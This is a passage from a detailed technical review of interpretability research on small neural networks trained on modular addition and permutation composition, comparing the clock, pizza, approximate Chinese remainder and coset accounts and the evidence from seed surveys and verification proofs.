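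The two-thirds of one-layer networks classed as non-circular do not necessarily use a third algorithm, because a network with perfect circles can fail the circularity score. Zhong and colleagues describe non-circular embeddings as ones that form no circle on any plane, but their score checks only four principal components. If two circles are equally large, the principal components can take any orthogonal directions within the four dimensions that the circles span, so each component may mix both frequencies. An even mixture gives a circularity score of only 50 percent.

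Zhong and colleagues show two examples of non-circular embeddings. In one, the first principal component is close to a straight line when the numbers are suitably ordered. In the other, the first three components trace a looping figure similar to a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at different frequencies along different axes. They left both for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* attributes the loops to plotting principal components with different frequencies against each other, based on a perceptron trained on addition modulo 91. The first two principal components of its embeddings both have frequency 35, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. The third and fourth both have frequency 8 and give another circle. But plotting the first against the third combines the two frequencies and gives a Lissajous curve.

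The paper presents this as the answer to all of Zhong and colleagues' open questions about non-circular embeddings. This explanation accounts well for the loops' shape, since any network with two clean circles produces them in its first three components. But it doesn't explain why so many networks fail the circularity test, which scores each component separately, so pure waves pass even if their frequencies differ.

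The straight line needs another explanation. A line that rises steadily and then jumps back to its starting point is a sum of one frequency and its multiples, and the strongest of these accounts for only 61 percent of the variation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports neurons with a similar mixture, including a group in a network trained on addition modulo 91 that combined the frequencies 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. The paper calls these fine-tuning neurons. They appeared in about a quarter of runs in a survey of 100,000 seeds, though the counting method was rough. They seem to play a minor role, because deleting a whole group of four barely changed the network's accuracy. Embeddings that give these neurons several multiples of one frequency would lower the circularity score, but neither paper tests whether this explains the lines.

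Many other non-circular networks may just be slightly impure. The same researchers trained 500 networks on addition modulo 59 for each combination of three designs and four widths. In the narrower networks, some neurons had a weaker second frequency alongside the main one, and this became less common as the number of neurons increased from 512 to over 16,000. Zhong and colleagues' transformers of width 128 have 512 neurons, the smallest number in this comparison. If these impurities also affect the embeddings, they could push a network below 99.5 percent circularity without changing how it adds.

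### How much the seed alone decides

Zhong and colleagues write that small changes in settings and in the starting weights can lead to different algorithms. Their sweeps support the claim about settings much better than the claim about starting weights. Each run had its own attention rate, and in the second sweep its own width too, so two runs that learned different algorithms usually differed in more than the seed. They report repeated runs at one setting for their perceptrons, but not for their transformers.

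The clearest sign of a seed effect is near the boundary, where clocks and pizzas mix. The first sweep fixes the width, so neighbouring runs differ only slightly in attention rate, and the rest of the difference comes from random choices. Far from the boundary one algorithm dominates, which suggests that the seed rarely overrides the attention rate there. Both observations apply only to circular networks. The seed may also affect whether a network's embeddings are circular, but the sweeps can't separate that effect from the effect of the settings. The seed does seem to matter in this way for the concatenating perceptrons, where some runs of the same design were circular and others were not. Among the transformers, the search at width 1,024 comes closest to a repeat at fixed settings. It took several tries to find one circular pizza, but the unsuccessful tries could have been clocks or non-circular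 networks.

Yip and colleagues' 151 constant-attention networks better show how the seed can affect the algorithm learned at an attention rate of zero. A sizeable minority of them departed from the usual pizza-like method.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* reports the largest later survey, with 703 one-layer networks for each of four designs: constant attention, ordinary attention, and perceptrons that add or concatenate the embeddings. Within each design, the runs differed only in their random choices. The researchers recorded which input pair activates each neuron most strongly. If a neuron receives only the average of the points on a circle that represent a and b, it should respond most strongly when a and b are equal. The neurons in the perceptrons that add did exactly this. Most neurons in both kinds of transformer peaked at or near equal inputs, with somewhat more exceptions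 under ordinary attention. In the concatenating perceptrons, the peaks were spread over the whole table of input pairs.

A smaller survey in the same paper covers networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 seeds per model. It classifies the shape formed by the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly produced a filled disc, the shape averaging gives. If that is typical, many networks with ordinary attention start with a pizza-like step, and the upper part of Zhong and colleagues' diagram is not a region of pure clocks.

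The researchers also recalculated gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, using all 205,379 combinations for the former instead of a sample of 100. Networks with ordinary attention covered a wide range on both scores, and some overlapped with constant-attention networks. Because the settings within a design were fixed, this spread must come from the random choices. It is the best available evidence that the seed alone can move a network a long way along the scale from pizza to clock. (Comparisons between the two kinds of transformer are less clean. The networks with ordinary attention trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay.)

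Distance irrelevance can change, however, without a change in algorithm. The paper traces the spread in scores to two causes: how far the neurons' strongest responses lie from equal inputs, and how well the network's frequencies complement one another. Only the first concerns how the network combines a and b. The second can change the score even in a network that is purely a pizza. If some circles give strong logits at the values of a − b where others give weak ones, the combined logit varies less with a − b, so noise makes up more of the remaining variation and the score rises.

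The seed strongly influences which frequencies a network learns. The survey of 100,000 seeds in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found that perceptrons trained on addition modulo 91 used each of the 45 possible frequencies about equally often, roughly 10,000 times each. The frequencies within one network were not independent, though. For example, a network that used frequency 2 was less likely to also use 1 or 4.

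## Whether clock and pizza are one algorithm

A group led by Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, of McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, argues that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. The question matters to people who reverse-engineer networks because many of them hope that networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms (the universality hypothesis), so that studying one network teaches them about others. Models A and B had the same task and nearly the same design, so if they really add in two different ways, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

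The group has made several versions of the claim, some better supported than others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) presents the clock and the pizza as two ways to carry out one abstract procedure, and accepts that the circuits may differ a lot. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (ICLR 2026) goes further and denies that the clock occurs naturally. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a short workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, calls the two circuits equivalent representations.

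### Exact and approximate cosets

The abstract procedure is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which replaces one large modular sum with several small ones. Take 9 + 10 mod 12. Since 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, it is enough to know the sum mod 3 and mod 4:

- Mod 3, 9 is 0 and 10 is 1, so the sum is 1. The candidates are 1, 4, 7 and 10.
- Mod 4, 9 is 1 and 10 is 2, so the sum is 3. The candidates are 3, 7 and 11.

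Only 7 is on both lists, so 9 + 10 = 7 mod 12. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder.

A network can do this sorting with circles. For p = 12, frequency 4 puts the numbers at three points, one of which holds 1, 4, 7 and 10. Frequency 3 puts them at four points, one of which holds 3, 7 and 11. A network with these two circles could use the exact theorem to find the answer.

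McCracken's group expected networks to do this whenever p had suitable factors. Early results looked promising, but in many networks only one frequency produced cosets. One perceptron trained on addition modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, used frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42. The last two are multiples of 7, so they put the 91 numbers at 13 points and give the sum mod 13. The first two put every number at its own point. Getting the sum mod 7 would require a frequency that is a multiple of 13, and the network had none. Yet the group found no real difference in behaviour between neurons with coset frequencies and neurons without them.

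So they loosened the definition. An approximate coset is a set of numbers that lie near one another on the circle, though not necessarily at the same point. Model A's largest circle has p = 59 and frequency 17, and neighbours on it are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. Two steps either way from 10 gives the approximate coset 55, 3, 10, 17, 24. The distance between neighbours is the step size d. For a prime p, it is the number for which kd leaves remainder 1, where k is the frequency. (If k and p share a factor, the same rule applies after dividing both by it.)

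### Simple neurons

The procedure also needs neurons that respond to approximate cosets. The group's model of such a neuron, the simple neuron, receives one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, both at the same frequency:

$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\psi)$$

The phases φ and ψ set which a and which b give the strongest response. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, the neuron's output weights follow a third cosine, which peaks at the sum of that a and b. With p = 59 and frequency 17, a neuron that responds most strongly to a = 10 and b = 20 raises the logit of 30 the most, and those of 23 and 37 nearly as much, since they are one step of 7 away. Together, many neurons with different phases single out the right neighbourhood for any pair of inputs.

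To compare neurons of different frequencies, the researchers renumber the inputs in steps of d, which they call remapping. This turns every frequency into frequency 1. After remapping, a neuron from a perceptron, one from Model A and one from Model B all show the same smooth wave when a varies and b stays at 5. This can't settle the dispute, because with b fixed, the clock's cos(w(a + b)) and the simple neuron's sum of two cosines are both waves in a, the second shifted up or down by a constant. The two forms can be told apart only when both inputs vary.

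A better test replaced neurons with their fitted formulas and checked whether the network still worked. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports results of this test for networks with up to four layers, trained over a grid of learning rates and weight decays with ten seeds at each point. In perceptrons, replacing the neurons in every layer with sums of cosines in a and b kept accuracy at 100 percent over a large part of the grid. In transformers, these sums worked for the first layer of neurons, but later layers also needed terms in cos(w(a + b)), the form of the clock's logits.

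The result for the first layer holds for ordinary attention as well as constant attention, which is hard to reconcile with the original account of the clock. If attention had multiplied the inputs together, the first ReLU layer should receive products, and sums of separate cosines should fit badly. But a bad fit may not lower accuracy, because a network can lose much of its margin before it gives a wrong answer.

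### How many frequencies the template needs

The group calls this procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. A network uses a modest number of frequencies, has simple neurons pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer at each frequency, and adds up their contributions to the logits. Each additional frequency narrows down the candidates, as the second list did for 9 + 10.

In the exact theorem, the number of separate remainders grows at most with the logarithm of p, because a number can't have more factors than that. McCracken and coauthors derive a similar count for random frequencies. They model the logit of answer c as a sum of m equally strong cosines, one per frequency, so the right answer gets m. They then ask how many frequencies it takes for every wrong answer to fall short by more than δm, with probability at least ρ. Their condition is

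$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For p = 59, a success probability of 0.5 and a margin δ of 0.1, the second term in the numerator is zero. The bound becomes m > 8.155/2.447 ≈ 3.33, so four frequencies are enough. The right answer then gets a logit of 4, and every wrong answer gets less than 3.6. Raising the success probability to 0.9 requires five frequencies. Keeping it at 0.5 but multiplying the modulus by 100, to 5,900, requires eight.

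The growth is slow because extra frequencies sharply reduce the chance that a wrong answer gets a high logit. An answer that is off by e gets a high logit only if ke/p is close to a whole number for every frequency k. With m random frequencies, the chance of this is roughly the volume of a small ball in m dimensions. The number of possible errors grows only in proportion to p, so a few extra frequencies make up for a much larger modulus.

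The paper presents this as a theorem, but its appendix derives it by approximation and calls it a heuristic. The derivation replaces the cosine with a parabola and, as a last step, simplifies the formula for the ball's volume. That last step loosens the bound unnecessarily, and without it the same estimate gives three random frequencies a 77 percent chance of success at p = 59. Model A's three main frequencies (17, 3 and 44) do much better than the guarantee. If its circles were equally strong and free of the pizza's weak spots, the highest-scoring wrong answer would be off by 20 and score 1.94 out of 3.

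Trained networks follow the predicted pattern. The group varied the modulus from single digits to 4,999 for perceptrons and to 4,013 for transformers. Logarithmic curves fitted the number of learned frequencies against the modulus well. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report nearly the same curve for networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention.

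This regularity is useful, but it's weak evidence that the two algorithms are the same. The derivation starts from logits of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) and does not depend on how a network computes them, so a network that multiplies and a network that averages would both need several circles to separate the right answer from its neighbours.

### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* examines the inputs to the ReLU neurons, which the frequency count does not cover. The researchers group all neurons of one frequency and treat their inputs as coordinates, so each pair (a, b) becomes one point. They then study what shape the 3,481 points for p = 59 form.

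For simple neurons, the answer follows from the identity for the cosine of a sum. The input to any such neuron equals

$$\cos\varphi\cos(wa)-\sin\varphi\sin(wa)+\cos\psi\cos(wb)-\sin\psi\sin(wb).$$

This is a weighted sum of four numbers, the coordinates of a's point and b's point on their circles. If the phases φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the four numbers enter only through two sums:

$$\cos\varphi\,(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb))-\sin\varphi\,(\sin(wa)+\sin(wb))$$

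Those two sums are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the neurons receive what the pizza algorithm computes, and the points fill a disc. If the phases differ, the neurons can keep all four coordinates. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where one angle gives a and the other gives b.

The difference between the disc and the torus matters when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the clock face. The disc represents each pair by its midpoint, which projects the torus's four dimensions onto two. On a mod 12 clock, the pairs 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 both have their midpoint at the centre, so they share a point on the disc. They have separate points on the torus, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87, 0.5, 0.87) for 8 and 2 and (0, −1, 0, 1) for 9 and 3.

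Perceptrons fit this well. In a perceptron that concatenates the two embeddings, four principal components each explained about a quarter of the variation in a group's inputs, as expected for a torus. Two components explained over 99 percent of the variation in a perceptron that adds the embeddings.

Surprisingly, two components explained over 99 percent of the variance in both Model A and Model B, whose trained weights Zhong and colleagues had made public. Model B, the standard example of a clock network, therefore also has a pizza-like disc at the input to its ReLU layer. The researchers used the original trained weights, so differences in settings can't explain the result.

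How much this result counts against the clock depends on how the clock is defined. *On the geometry and topology of representations* takes it to mean that attention has finished adding the angles before the ReLU layer. The inputs to that layer would then lie on a circle, positioned by a + b, and the disc rules this out, at least for the frequency shown (21). Nanda and colleagues described a looser version, in which attention did the multiplying at only two of the five frequencies. The disc supports a pizza-like reading of the other three. It is weaker evidence about the two where attention multiplied, because the comparison used Model B rather than Nanda and colleagues' network.

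The theorem alone can't exclude the clock. According to the paper, a clock representation is impossible under the theorem's assumptions, but one of these is that every neuron is simple. A simple neuron has no product of a and b in its input, so this assumption rules out the clock before the proof begins. The case against the clock therefore depends on the measurements that show first-layer neurons to be simple, and these have exceptions. An appendix reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term in a + b at the same frequency. The researchers describe attention there as a non-linearity too weak to give all the neurons such a term.

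The split into disc and torus is also less sharp in practice than in the proof. Even a tiny difference between the phases adds the other two dimensions. Trained transformers have phases that are nearly but not exactly equal, so their shape is, strictly, a very flat torus.

### Distances between the architectures

One disc in one network could be a fluke, so the group also surveyed many one-layer networks. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b, so the input pair that activates a neuron most shows how closely its phases agree. These pairs, collected over many networks, form a phase alignment distribution. A second version uses the centre of mass of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

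The paper compares two designs by computing the maximum mean discrepancy between their distributions, which is 0 for identical distributions and can reach about 1.41. For constant versus ordinary attention, the main text gives 0.0237 by peak and 0.0181 by centre of mass, while an appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for what should be the same comparison. The difference between the two sets of values is unexplained, but all four are small.

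The distance is small, but by the group's own analysis the two kinds of transformer do have different phase alignment distributions. The appendix reports p-values of 0.0000 and 0.0084 for its two figures, from tests that reshuffled the pooled data 50,000 times. The size of the distance is more useful than these p-values, because with 20,000 sampled points per design the test detects even tiny differences, and it treats neurons from the same network as unrelated, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

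The paper also describes its sample inconsistently. The main text reports 703 networks across four architectures, apparently in total, while two appendices give 703 for each architecture. The appendices are probably right, since 703 isn't divisible by four. That would make the total 2,812. Each network trained on 90 percent of the addition table. The general settings list 1,024 neurons per layer, but the appendix on distances from a = b gives 512.

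The same paper's appendices also compare the designs on Zhong and colleagues' two scores. The table shows the resulting distances next to those for peak responses.

| Designs compared | Peak response | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| adding perceptron and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| adding perceptron and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
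| ordinary attention and concatenating perceptron | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| constant attention and concatenating perceptron | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| adding and concatenating perceptrons | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

In every column, the two transformers are the closest pair. This is good evidence for the group's main point, that the attention setting has less effect than whether a perceptron adds or concatenates its embeddings. But in the middle column the transformers are still more than half the maximum distance apart, which the paper itself calls a very strong difference. The gradient score also separates the two kinds of attention fairly well, though it fails for some individual networks.

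These distances don't measure how large a gap is in the original units. The method sets its scale from the typical distance between data points, so two tight clusters with a small gap between them can score almost as high as two clusters that are far apart. For example, the adding perceptron's gradients for a and b are identical by design, so its symmetricity is always exactly 1. A constant-attention network that always scored 0.98 would be very far from it by this measure, even though their scores differ by only 0.02 on Zhong and colleagues' scale.

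The appendix does not account for this when it concludes from the large distances that neither kind of transformer performs vector addition. That conclusion seems implausible for constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight. It also conflicts with a heading in the main text that describes the two transformers and the adding perceptron as nearly the same. The distances more likely come from the path that carries b's embedding around the attention layer, which lets the phases for a and b differ slightly.

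### What becomes of the original gap

Zhong and colleagues' case rested partly on a gap in distance irrelevance, 0.17 for Model A against 0.85 for Model B. The later survey doesn't dispute either score, but it found that networks with ordinary attention cover a wide range of scores, so 0.85 describes Model B rather than ordinary attention in general. Comparing hundreds of networks instead of one of each design leaves a modest distance of 0.208 between the two designs.

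The gap between the two individual networks also needs explaining, since both have a disc in the first layer. The score limits how much of the variance in the correct logits the difference a − b can account for. If the spread within groups of equal difference averages 0.85 of the total spread, the limit is 28 percent (1 − 0.85²). For Model A it is 97 percent. Similar inputs to the ReLU layer evidently led to rather different outputs.

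*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that the outputs of Model A and Model B should be alike. The researchers added up the activity of all neurons in a group after the ReLU and found that, in both models, the total was highest near a = b and fell off smoothly. They infer that the logits must depend on a − b in both. But they acknowledge that the network never computes that total. The output weights are positive for some neurons and negative for others, so a dependence on a − b can largely cancel before it reaches the logits. Zhong and colleagues measured Model B's logits directly and found little dependence on a − b.

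A disc can lead to clock-like logits in at least two ways. One is correction inside an averaging network. This happens in Yip and colleagues' main network, whose complete logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, and it may also happen in Model B.

The other involves the part of Model B's first-layer inputs that the disc leaves out, which is less than 1 percent of the variance. The disc contributes almost nothing for two numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. A small product term from attention could therefore decide the answer for just those pairs, where the pizza algorithm fails, while adding little to a total over all pairs.

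The gradient scores (99.4 percent for Model A and 33.4 percent for Model B) are easier to reconcile with the disc. First-layer inputs show where the 3,481 actual pairs end up, while a gradient shows what would happen if an embedding moved away from its trained position to a place no input occupies. Such a move also changes the attention weights in Model B, which cannot happen in Model A. Two networks can therefore agree closely on every pair and still have quite different gradients. Whether this difference makes them different algorithms depends on whether an algorithm includes what a network would do with inputs that never occur.

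### Circles, rings and their thickness

For networks with more than one layer, the researchers estimated Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a shape. A disc has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, a circle has 1, 1, 0, and a torus has 1, 2, 1. The researchers used persistent homology, which joins nearby points at increasing distances and records which holes last. They applied this method to their smaller survey, which covered networks with one to three layers.

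From the second layer on, both kinds of transformer and the adding perceptrons had discs or circles, with fewer discs in the transformers that used ordinary attention. The concatenating perceptrons went directly from a torus to a circle. The researchers expected circles in all the logits. The method classified some as discs, but in every such case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

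All the designs thus end with much the same topology. But a ring has the same Betti numbers as a circle regardless of its thickness, which is what separates the two logit formulas. For a single frequency, pure clock logits form a thin circle because every pair of inputs gets the same strength. Pure pizza logits are multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which ranges from 0.027 to 1 when p = 59, so they form a ring thick enough to almost fill its hole. Counting holes correctly would therefore put both in one class without testing the distinction Zhong and colleagues drew between them.

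### At what level the algorithms are the same

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* discusses this question in an appendix, using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, and how it physically carries out that procedure. The paper places its common solution at the first level. This is surprising for something called an algorithm, because any two networks that add correctly solve the same problem. Elsewhere, the paper treats the template as a procedure for the whole network, and the clock and pizza as ways to compute its parts.

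A similar difficulty affects the hypothesis in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that all four designs compute the same map from the torus to the circle. The paper's formula for this map is the pair of trigonometric identities from step 2 of the clock, which define the addition of two angles. Any network that places its inputs on circles and correctly adds their angles computes this map, so two networks can both compute it and still use different algorithms.

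The template is less informative than it could be because its claim about approximate cosets is hard for an accurate network to violate. The definition allows any number of steps in either direction, up to the whole circle. With p = 59, a plain cosine is positive on 29 of the 59 numbers, and those 29 already count as an approximate coset. According to the appendix with the proof, any neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies the theorem. The claim allows both clocks and pizzas, but it does exclude lookup tables. A large enough network could in principle store all 3,481 sums one by one with no periodic neurons, and the group's experiments show that trained networks don't do this.

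The logarithmic count is easier to violate, and some accurate networks violate it. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, which is 29 for p = 59. Adding either an embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, and the group doesn't know why. A few networks at the edge of the tested settings solve the task with a single frequency, though with poor margins.

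The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem also suggests that, when p is composite, networks should use frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others. In 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, every design used them more often. But in the same paper's much larger survey of perceptrons modulo 91, all 45 frequencies were about equally common, including the nine that give exact cosets, so the pattern isn't general.

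The remaining claim, about the first layer, is testable and mostly true. Networks with ordinary attention usually begin by averaging their inputs, much as constant-attention networks do. Zhong and colleagues did not know this, and it makes the label "clock" misleading as a description of what attention does in Model B. The two kinds of network can still compute different logits, as the scores for Models A and B show. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, gives a description that fits both sets of measurements, in which both designs have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and in the logits. This is a milder claim than that the clock doesn't occur. Outside the group, Sager and colleagues still treat the two formulas as distinct in 2026.

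An experiment could narrow the disagreement by keeping only the disc part of Model B's first-layer inputs, which removes the remaining 1 percent, and measuring the logits again. If distance irrelevance fell from 0.85 towards Model A's 0.17, that 1 percent would be responsible for Model B's clock-like behaviour. If distance irrelevance stayed high, Model B would be an averaging network with good corrections, and the best-known example of the clock algorithm would be a form of the pizza algorithm.

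## Other group operations and other tasks

The variety among networks trained on modular addition might be specific to that task, which is unusually simple. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on other tasks, such as composing permutations, counting symbols and turning statements into questions.

### Shuffles as a group

There are six ways to shuffle three objects in a row, counting the one that leaves them in place. They turn ABC into ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB or CBA. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. For example, swapping the first two objects turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so order matters.

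The six shuffles form a group. This means that combining any two gives one of the six, one shuffle changes nothing, and each can be undone by one of the six. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p. Adding 0 changes nothing, and adding p − a undoes adding a.

Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so the table of all pairs of shuffles has 14,400 cells. Power and colleagues used this harder table to measure how the time to generalize depends on the training fraction. Later researchers mostly used a perceptron with 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the first and second shuffle.

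### Matrices in place of angles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extend the clock algorithm to every finite group. The clock treats each number as a rotation. A rotation is a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. Shuffles also have matrices. The one for swapping the first two of three objects is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

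which turns the column A, B, C into B, A, C. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle.

A set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's operations combine is called a representation. Each one splits into basic building blocks, the irreducible representations. In modular addition these correspond to the frequencies, so learning a different frequency is a special case of learning a different representation. The shuffles of five objects have seven irreducible representations, one of which assigns 1 to everything and is useless here. Two of the others are important for what follows:

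- The sign is a single number, +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.
- The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices. It is what remains of the 5 × 5 shuffle matrices after removing the one direction that no shuffle changes.

In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings store the matrices for a and b, the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output weights compare the product with the matrix of each possible answer c:

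$$\text{logit}(c)=\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

Here ρ is the representation and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For the rotations of modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's formula. For the standard representation, it is the number of objects that c puts in the right slot, minus one. The right answer therefore gets 4, and an answer that is off by one swap gets 2. A permutation's sign helps separate these two, because one extra swap reverses it.

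In one network that Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail, 119 of the 128 neurons used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation and two were inactive. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70 percent. Removing the standard representation's part raised the loss to 7.23, above the 4.79 that results from giving all 120 answers the same logit.

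The middle step is the weak point. The ReLU layer's output contained the products, but Chughtai and colleagues did not show how ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices. Nanda and colleagues' account of the clock has the same gap.

### How the components vary by seed

Chughtai and colleagues then trained the same design with 50 seeds. The sign and standard representations were the most common components. Another 4 × 4 representation (the standard one multiplied by the sign) and two 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, all three at similar rates. The 6 × 6 representation never appeared. Most runs had two components, typically the sign and standard representations, but some had more.

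The order of learning was also only partly regular. The sign came first, at around step 250 in the main network, and the standard representation came at around step 50,000. The sign alone can't solve the task because it only halves the number of candidate answers. In one run, two representations developed at different times, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose in two stages.

The researchers also trained perceptrons and transformers on seven groups with four seeds each, or 56 networks in all. Every network used the same family of solutions, but which members it used depended on the seed. They call this weak universality. The transformers used fewer representations than the perceptrons, although they had more parameters.

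The same pattern appears in modular addition, where the seed changes the frequencies much more readily than it changes the method. The difference matters slightly more for shuffles, because a 4 × 4 representation and a 5 × 5 one are different objects, while renumbering the inputs turns one frequency modulo a prime into another.

### Cosets in place of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same design on the same task but concluded instead that the neurons test for membership in cosets. They found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, except for the sign, which is a single number. For shuffles, one kind of coset is the set of all shuffles that move a particular object to a particular slot. For example, the shuffles that put A in slot 3 form a coset, which has two members when there are three objects and 24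 when there are five.

With three objects, a neuron can test for this coset by assigning the numbers 2, 0 and −2 to positions 1, 2 and 3. The first embedding supplies the number of the position where the first shuffle puts A. The second embedding subtracts the number of the position from which the second shuffle fills slot 3. If A ends up in slot 3, these positions are the same and the sum is zero. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. When it is positive, the neuron activates and its output weights lower the logits of all answers that put A in slot 3. ReLU outputs zero when the sum is negative, so other neurons have to cover those cases.

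The neuron only compares two numbers, without multiplying matrices. Similarly, the pizza algorithm uses absolute values where the clock algorithm requires products.

The evidence comes from 128 networks trained on shuffles of five objects and 100 trained on shuffles of six. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the shuffles that leave A in place. For each neuron, the researchers searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's inputs. By their measure, more than 99.2 percent of neurons were concentrated on cosets, and in most of these the inputs hardly varied within a coset. Deleting the neurons that were not concentrated on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and reduced it to 99 and 98 percent in the other two.

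The mix of cosets also varied by seed. Every network had a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons that track where one object goes. When a network relied mainly on one kind of coset, it was usually the latter. Many networks combined several kinds, often with one or two neurons for a rare one. (Each run also drew its own training set, so these differences don't come from the starting weights alone.)

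### Why the same data fit both accounts

It is hard to tell from the logits which account is right. Under the matrix account, the standard representation's logit counts the objects that an answer puts in the right slot. Under the coset account, the network adds up evidence about which object goes where, and the total is similar to that count. Stander and colleagues prove that the two quantities are correlated in such cases.

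Their main argument against the matrices is that cosets and representations don't match one to one. The group of shuffles of five objects has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. The output weights of neurons that tested for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons with the same type of subgroup but different cosets. This counts against representations as the real units, because neurons with the same representation should then work together.

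They also altered the networks to test predictions of the coset account. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both did no harm, as expected if the two inputs have to cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which makes sense if ReLU had hurt performance by discarding negative sums.

These tests turned out to be weaker than they looked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets, so the coset account must be false there. The results nevertheless went in the same direction:

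| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles of five | Accuracy, addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |

A network without coset neurons passes all these tests, so passing them is little evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have been evidence against it.

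### A shared list of numbers

Wu and colleagues propose an account that includes both earlier ones. They agree that each neuron uses one irreducible representation and that its inputs are constant on cosets, and they prove that a neuron has both properties if and only if it has a more specific form. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together.

The three-object example shows the missing part. A network needs one neuron for each combination of object and slot, which makes nine, and all nine should use the same list of numbers for the positions. Take the list 2, 0, −2 again, and let the first shuffle swap the first two objects and the second swap the last two. The correct result is BCA. The activity of the nine neurons is:

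| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each answer's logit is the negative sum of the activity of the three neurons that match its placements. BCA puts B in slot 1, C in slot 2 and A in slot 3, and all three of those neurons are inactive, so its logit is 0. ACB and BAC get −2, while ABC, CAB and CBA get −4. Some neurons are inactive even though their placement is wrong, such as the one for A in slot 1, but every wrong answer contains at least one placement whose neuron is active.

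With a shared list, the penalty for a wrong answer depends only on how it differs from the right one, so the right answer leads by the same margin (2 in this example) for every pair of inputs. If each neuron had its own list, every neuron could still be a perfect coset neuron, but the margin would vary from pair to pair and might disappear for some.

The general version replaces the three positions with a set of points that the representation's matrices permute. For four objects and the standard representation, these points are the corners of a tetrahedron. The network then needs a neuron for each ordered pair of points.

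### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects. All 100 had the same training set, so the differences between them come from the starting weights. For each network, they tried to prove a minimum accuracy from the explanation:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealized network's right answer wins.
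3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

If the new account is correct, step 2 is quick, because one pair of inputs gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs. If the account is wrong, the idealized network is far from the real one and the proof covers few pairs or none, but it can't produce a false guarantee.

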